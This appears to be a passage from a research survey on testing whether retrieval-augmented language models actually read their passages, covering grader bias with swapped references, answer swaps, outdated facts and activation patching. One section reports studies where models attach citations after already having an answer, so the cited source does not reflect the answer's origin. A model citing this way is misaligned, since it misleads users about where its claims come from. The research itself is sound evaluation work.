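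The grader saw each candidate with each reference. Its task was always to accept the candidate if it agreed with the reference supplied and reject it otherwise, whatever the truth. If $\text{ACC}^o$ is the grader's accuracy with the original references and $\text{ACC}^s$ its accuracy with the swapped ones, the cost of the swap is

$$\text{RPAG} = \text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s$$

RPAG stands for reference-polarity accuracy gap. The table gives results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The last two columns cover the swapped references only.

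| Grader | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Accepts answers that match the swapped reference | Rejects answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o did no better with the swapped references than a grader that rejects every answer, which would score 50%. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. GPT-5 lost only 2.3, so this is not a problem with every current grader. (The last two columns for the reasoning version average 84.5%, slightly below the 85.2% that Lee and colleagues report as its overall accuracy.)

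The two Qwen models also failed in different ways, which would bias an answer-swap test in opposite directions. The ordinary version usually rejected answers that matched the false reference. On questions like these, it would accept only about 15 in 100 answers from a system that followed every altered passage, so the system would seem to ignore its passages. The reasoning version accepted nearly all answers that matched the false reference, but it also accepted about a quarter of the true answers that contradicted it. With this version as the grader, a system that answered entirely from memory could seem to follow its passages about a quarter of the time.

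These graders can compare two answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced a reference with the wrong answer in the grader's memory, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The failure therefore seems to come from a conflict between the reference and the grader's memory, much as it does when a model does not follow an altered passage. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's gap was 37.3 points with random swaps and 13.0 with plausible ones. Random swaps resemble corpus substitution, so researchers who use corpus substitution should probably expect the larger error.

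Telling GPT-4o to judge solely by the reference reduced its gap on SciQ only from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step increased the gap to 66.2. In one example, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer was Shere Khan, then marked the candidate incorrect. Written reasoning therefore gave GPT-4o more opportunity to overrule the reference, although the reasoning version of Qwen did much better than the ordinary one.

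Graders that check answers against passages also need the version of the passage that the model was given. In an example from *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the experimenters changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and a model repeated the 35%. That answer is faithful to the altered passage, but a grader checking it against the original would mark it false.

A simple precaution is to check for an exact match first and give the grader only the pairs of answers that don't match. For a joint entity swap, the grader can compare the two answers using only the original question, so its judgment doesn't depend on the edited claim that Stephen Graham starred in *Law & Order*.

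### Answers that change by themselves

A model that samples its words may write "624 CE" on one run and "13 March 624 CE" on the next, even with the same input. An experimenter who runs the original and edited inputs only once each would attribute both the random variation and the difference in precision to the edit.

The remedy is to run the original input at least twice and compare those answers with each other, using the same matching rule as for the edited input. Let $b$ be the share of answers that change between two runs on the original input, and $c$ the share that change after the edit. If random changes and those due to the edit are independent and never cancel out, the share that the edit itself changes is

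$$e = \frac{c-b}{1-b}$$

Suppose 27% of answers change after an edit, but 10% change between identical runs. The edit then accounts for changes in about 19% of answers.

Stable averages can't replace this comparison. Zhou and colleagues ran six systems five times each with sampling, and the rate at which the systems adopted the planted answer was stable, with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. But if 50 answers change from the original to the substitute and 50 others change from the substitute to the original, the average stays the same even though 100 answers have changed. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also includes repeated runs alongside tests with corrupted retrieval.

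If a model always picks its most likely output, repeated runs should be nearly identical, so the experimenter needs a harmless edit as the baseline instead. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), removing the correct answer from the context lowered F1 by 37 to 65 points, while a placebo edit of the same length lowered it by 0 to 13. Without a placebo for comparison, a 13-point fall would look like a substantial effect. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) likewise pairs its edits with matched sham edits. For a joint entity swap, a suitable baseline would be to replace the entity's name with another name for the same entity in both the question and the passages.

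### Sorting the 27 changed answers

Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 27 changes were linking errors and how many were granularity mismatches. An experimenter with access to the answers could sort them as follows:

1. Check whether the new entity replaced the old one correctly in both the question and the passages. If it didn't, remove the question from the test, as with "Jai Ho".
2. Rerun the original input. If the answer changes here too, the swap may not be responsible.
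3. Ask whether either answer would satisfy someone asking the original question. If both would, and the passages support any extra detail, count the answer as unchanged.
4. Count whatever remains as a real change.

The first step must come before the second because a failed swap can also produce an answer of different precision, and that pair of answers would not show how FiD handles a successful swap. The second step should find little if FiD always gave its most likely output, so the calculation below omits it.

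Let $L$ be the number of linking errors, $G$ the number of granularity mismatches that count as unchanged, and $R$ the number of real changes, so that $L + G + R = 27$. Linking errors leave the test, and granularity mismatches join the 73 unchanged answers. The corrected share of stable answers is

$$S = \frac{73+G}{100-L}$$

The paper gives one example of each kind of error. If the date example counts as unchanged, $L$ and $G$ are both at least 1, and there can be at most 25 real changes. The three corrected answers suggest at least three real changes, but this is not certain, because a more precise version of the same answer can also go from wrong to right under exact match.

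| Split | Linking errors | Granularity mismatches | Real changes | Stable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors possible | 1 | 1 | 25 | 74.7% |
| Illustrative split | 6 | 5 | 16 | 83.0% |
| Three real changes, mostly linking errors | 23 | 1 | 3 | 96.1% |
| Three real changes, mostly granularity mismatches | 1 | 23 | 3 | 97.0% |

The corrected figure is therefore between about 75% and 97%, or as high as 100% if none of the three corrections was a real change. Nothing in the paper supports the illustrative split over any other. Liu and colleagues write that the swap worked as intended in the great majority of cases, which makes 23 linking errors unlikely but doesn't limit the number of granularity mismatches in the same way.

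These bounds also assume that all 73 unchanged answers came from successful swaps. If ten did not, the illustrative split would give 68 stable answers out of 84, or 81.0%. By contrast, sorting the changed answers alone can only raise the original 73%.

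## What the tests establish about evidence use

Even when every swap is clean and the grading is accurate, "the model used its evidence" can mean several things. The table separates four that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on having some relevant passage | The model loses the answer when random passages replace the retrieved ones | The passage may only have helped the model remember |
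| The answer depends on what the passage says | The model gives the substitute after an answer swap | The model may have copied a name from a sentence that does not support it |
| The passage supports the answer | A careful reader agrees that the answer follows from the passage | The model may have answered from memory |
| The cited passage produced the answer | The answer follows edits to the cited passage but not edits to the others | The passage may not support the answer |

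A model can use a passage that does not support its answer. GPT-4o recovered "Simferopol" only after a document gave the name as "Simpsonsopolis", so it needed the document but did not copy the name from it. FiD often copied answers from sentences that researchers had edited to contradict those answers. Anyone can check whether a passage supports an answer by comparing the two texts, without running the model, so support can't show where the model got its answer.

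### When the model knows the answer and also reads it

A random-passage test can miss a model's use of the evidence if the model has also memorized the answer. Suppose a model has memorized that Wilhelm Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but takes its answer from the passages whenever they contain one. It answers "Röntgen" with the retrieved passages, and it gives the same answer from memory when they are replaced with passages about ferry timetables. An entity-swap test does detect that the model uses the evidence, because the model answers "Marie Curie" when the experimenter replaces Röntgen with Marie Curie in the retrieved passages.

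The tests give different results because the model can get an answer from either the retrieved passage or what it remembers from training. When a random passage replaces the retrieved one, the model can still give the same answer from memory. When the answer in the passage is swapped for a different one, the passage conflicts with the model's memory, so the model's answer shows which one it followed.

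Any measure based on removal has this problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the influence of a document $d$ on a claim $c$ as

$$\mathrm{CAS}(d,c) = P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

If a model answers "Röntgen" with probability 0.98 when it has the passage and 0.95 when it doesn't, the score is only 0.03, even if the model uses the passage. The score shows whether the model needs the passage, which is useful to know but different from whether the model uses it.

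In real data, passages often contain answers that the model can also produce without them. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims whose values Qwen2.5-7B could produce with no passages. When they changed the value in the passages, the model gave the false value for 191 of these claims (87%), even though a closed-book comparison would suggest that it didn't need the passages for any of them.

They also tested ContextCite, a method that estimates the influence of parts of the context by deleting them in 64 random combinations. Given one claim that Qwen2.5-7B had remembered and one that it had read, ContextCite would identify the one it had read about 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their explanation is that a deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas a swap forces the model to choose between two answers.

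Passages can also be redundant, as *CUE-R* found for a few questions, so a cited passage that seems to have no influence is not necessarily a false citation. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer that cited exactly the articles HotpotQA marks as evidence. Removing one cited article had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. The model may already have known what the cited article said.

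A swap shows that the passage prevails when it conflicts with the model's memory, but in the original input the two agreed. If each was sufficient on its own, it may not make sense to ask which one produced the answer. Some responses clearly show that both were active. When the passages dated the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the false year but added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. In about a quarter of all cases, it gave the false value, stated the true one and objected to the source, which the smaller Qwen models almost never did.

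Redundancy also complicates the ELI5 result, in which random passages barely changed a system's long answers. If the system had memorized much of what its original passages contained, its answers could have stayed similar even if it had been reading them. Abbas and colleagues ran their swap test on ELI5 with Qwen2.5-7B, and the model repeated the original value in only 4 of 89 usable cases. This shows that a model can follow its passages on ELI5, at least for dates and numbers. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the model was different and the test covered only answers containing a value that also appeared in the passages, which favours cases of reading.

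### When strange input causes the collapse

A random-passage test can also exaggerate how much a model depends on its evidence, because irrelevant text can suppress recall, as it seemed to in Pandey's experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier work in which six language models left over 60% of their stored answers unused when the prompt included other text.

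Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured how much of this loss comes from refusals. They sorted questions by whether a model could answer them unaided. Of the questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer unaided, it refused none when it had no passages, 35.5% when it had ten passages without the answer, and none when one of the ten passages was useful.

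After fine-tuning on questions that always came with a useful passage and a correct answer, the model no longer refused any of these questions, even with ten irrelevant passages. This is consistent with the gains that Amiraz and colleagues saw from fine-tuning.

The irrelevant passages in this experiment were hard negatives, which an ordinary search might well return, so real retrieval failures can also make models refuse. Random passages are a more extreme change. A search that misses the key passage about Röntgen will probably still return text about the Nobel Prize, some of which may help the model recall the answer. A hundred passages about unrelated subjects provide no such help and are unlike anything in FiD's training data. FiD's score of 3.6% with random passages is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do when its retriever fails.

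Questions on which the retriever actually failed would give a better estimate. These questions are probably harder than average, so the experimenter should compare the model's accuracy on them with its closed-book accuracy on the same questions.

In an answer swap, strange input has the opposite effect and makes models seem to rely more on memory. Abbas and colleagues measured this by varying how far they moved each date and counting how often the model repeated the original date.

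| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The largest changes to the passages more than tripled the smaller model's apparent use of memory. But if a passage dates the first iPhone to the 19th century, a model may read it correctly and still answer from memory because the date is implausible. The smallest changes are the best test of whether a model reads the passage, because they are more plausible.

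### What an average can hide

The 8.2% figure for Qwen2.5-7B is an average over two groups of claims. The model repeated the original value for 13.2% of the claims whose values it could produce without passages, but for only 2.9% of the rest. Its average would therefore have been higher on a benchmark with more familiar facts.

Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern in some newer models. In the experiment, a false sentence preceded each of 450 questions about entities of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 94.7% of the time for the least popular entities and 72.0% for the most popular. The other four models followed it at least 94% of the time in both groups. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false sentence, popularity mattered for all five, and Llama's rates fell to 84.6% for the least popular entities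 and 53.8% for the most popular.

Two systems can also have the same average scores but use evidence differently. Suppose that two systems each answer 1,000 questions correctly, and that random passages reduce both to 500. The first system answers those 500 from memory without using the passages. The second could also answer those 500 from memory, but it uses the passages for every question. If the answers in the passages were replaced with substitutes, the first system would give the substitute on 500 questions and the second on all 1,000.

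To find such differences, an experimenter can run both tests on the same questions and sort the results question by question.

| With random passages | After an answer swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the answer | Gives the substitute | The model takes the answer from the passage and can't recall it, at least with irrelevant text present |
| Keeps the answer | Gives the substitute | The model knows the answer and also reads it |
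| Keeps the answer | Keeps the answer | The model answers from memory |
| Loses the answer | Keeps the answer | The passage helps the model remember, or the swap left a clue behind |

This design identifies redundancy directly, but like the swap itself, it can't rule out type-matching.

### Facts that changed after training

Experimenters can also separate reading from recall by using facts that have changed since the model was trained. For example, a model trained before a footballer's transfer may have learned the old club, while an up-to-date web page lists the new one. This avoids many of the objections to artificial conflicts because the experimenter doesn't have to edit anything.

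In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, all of which changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models. The facts cover drug labels, company finances, sports transfers, deaths, company officers and the classification of chemicals. The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, with its own web search. Then, for each of 223 facts, they gave Luna and six open-weight model configurations the same ten search results, which always included a page with the current answer. The models could choose which pages to open.

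Without search, Luna correctly answered only 23.3% of 103 open questions. With the fixed search results, the seven configurations correctly answered between 85.8% and 95.4% of the questions they didn't decline. Since the facts changed after training, most of these correct answers must have come from the search results.

The models often answered from the snippets in the search results without opening a page. When Luna used its own web search, it did this in 53.6% of searches. With the fixed results, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across the seven configurations pooled in the table.

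| What the model did | Outdated answers | Citations that contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

This association doesn't show that opening a page prevents errors. Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate configuration, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models.

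A second experiment deals with this by comparing each model's answers under two conditions. Walters and colleagues asked three models whether 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs were accurate. The models either had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page in the search results or were given the page in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim when searching | Accepted it with the page in the prompt |
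|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma could evidently use the page when it was supplied, but it had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. However, supplying the page also removed the competing search results, and for 70% of the sports facts at least one search snippet still gave the old club.

Real changes have a weakness compared with artificial swaps, because an outdated answer need not come from memory. In one case, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It cited an outdated article on PayPal's website but had not opened any page. The name may have come from memory or from a snippet. An answer swap avoids this ambiguity if it removes the original answer from every passage.

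Qwen's results are also hard to explain by memory alone. It accepted only 1 of the 50 outdated claims when given no evidence, perhaps because the prompt allowed it to answer that it could not verify them. It accepted 8 when given the correct page.

Walters and colleagues examined the models' internal layers to see what happens in such failures. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts any layer's state into scores for possible next words. The researchers used it and a related method to track the scores of the old and new clubs just before the model answered.

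When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club's score rose above the old club's in the upper layers and stayed higher. In the 13 cases it got wrong, the new club scored higher for a while, but the old club passed it in the final layers. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma's failures, the old club's score rose first and stayed higher. In all three models, adding the page raised the new club's score even in failures, though by less than in successes. So the page had some effect on the model's internal state even when the answer did not reflect it.

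These readings are correlational. The researchers observed the layers but did not change them, so they can't tell whether the late rise of the old club caused the wrong answer or only accompanied it. Every prompt in this experiment also included a statement naming the old club, so the conflict was partly between two pieces of text in the prompt. The old answer may have come as much from that statement as from the model's weights.

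### Citations attached after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. The paper calls a citation post-rationalized if the model already had its answer and then searched for a document to support it.

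The researchers tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to give answers with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited, typically two to four tokens, added it to the end of another document and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they treated this as a sign of post-rationalization.

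| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original phrase, roughly two thirds of the total. The often-quoted figure of "up to 57%" comes from one model and one condition, in which the researchers planted the phrase in a relevant document. It doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, although *The Deterministic Horizon* presents it as applying to current systems in general.

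Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted phrase. When they planted a four-word phrase in a relevant but uncited passage, the model cited that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions and for 2.9% to 14.8% on three other datasets. They counted every claim, including those the model reworded, which explains some of the difference from the earlier 57%. The models and the choice of phrases also differed.

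The control matters most for passages the model had already cited for something else. When any citation of the altered passage counted, the rate was 79% to 90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because the researchers had chosen passages the model already cited. When only citations for the relevant claim counted, the rate was 10.6% to 19.7%.

A moved citation doesn't clearly show that the model answered from memory. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. It could have read the answer in Ledger's article both times and chosen the citation separately. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the claim's words, so the model might be following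 the instruction to cite the passages. The experiment shows only that a citation doesn't reliably identify where an answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None was measurably more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly less so. This is consistent with *MedAgent-R1*, where the same kind of reward left the model less dependent on its search results.

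The value swaps by Abbas and colleagues are better evidence that some cited answers come from memory, because the swaps removed the original value from the passages. The researchers' first estimate of the rate was about twice as high as their later one, because they had edited the passages but not the titles, so a model that read the original year in a title seemed to be remembering it.

### Evidence from inside the models

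Tests that change the input give only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. A few researchers have changed the internal state directly, which gives stronger evidence about causes than the layer readings above.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the copied activations made the model start or stop citing, that part of the model must influence the decision.

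For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model seemed to check whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or disrupt the citation. Activity at the point where the model produced the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss concluded that the model can choose a citation through a process that runs alongside answering, which fits how the citation moved in the Heath Ledger example.

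The conclusion needs some caution because the irrelevant documents stated facts about other subjects, so the model could recognise them by matching names, without a deeper check. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they haven't shown that the two processes are separate.

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) altered a model's activations to influence whether it answered from memory or from context. They compared the model's average internal state when a name appeared in an irrelevant sentence with its state when the name appeared in a relevant but false one. Adding a multiple of the difference to the activations pushed the model towards recall, and subtracting it pushed the model towards copying.

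The models received questions they could answer from memory, along with a confident false statement. Without the intervention, they almost never gave the true answer. With it, the best results on PopQA were 66% for Gemma2-2B, about 74% for T5Gemma-2B and 25% for OLMo-2-1B. In many cases, then, the true answer was still available inside the model while it was copying the false one. This directly supports the account of redundancy given above. A model that adopts the substitute in an answer swap may well have the original answer in memory, so its response shows which source it followed but not whether it had another.

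Interventions can be unnatural too. The researchers could restore recall only by changing the activations at the false name itself, and this took a much larger change than inducing copying did. Still larger changes made the models produce nonsense. The experiment also used short synthetic sentences and models with one or two billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to large models reading ordinary search results.
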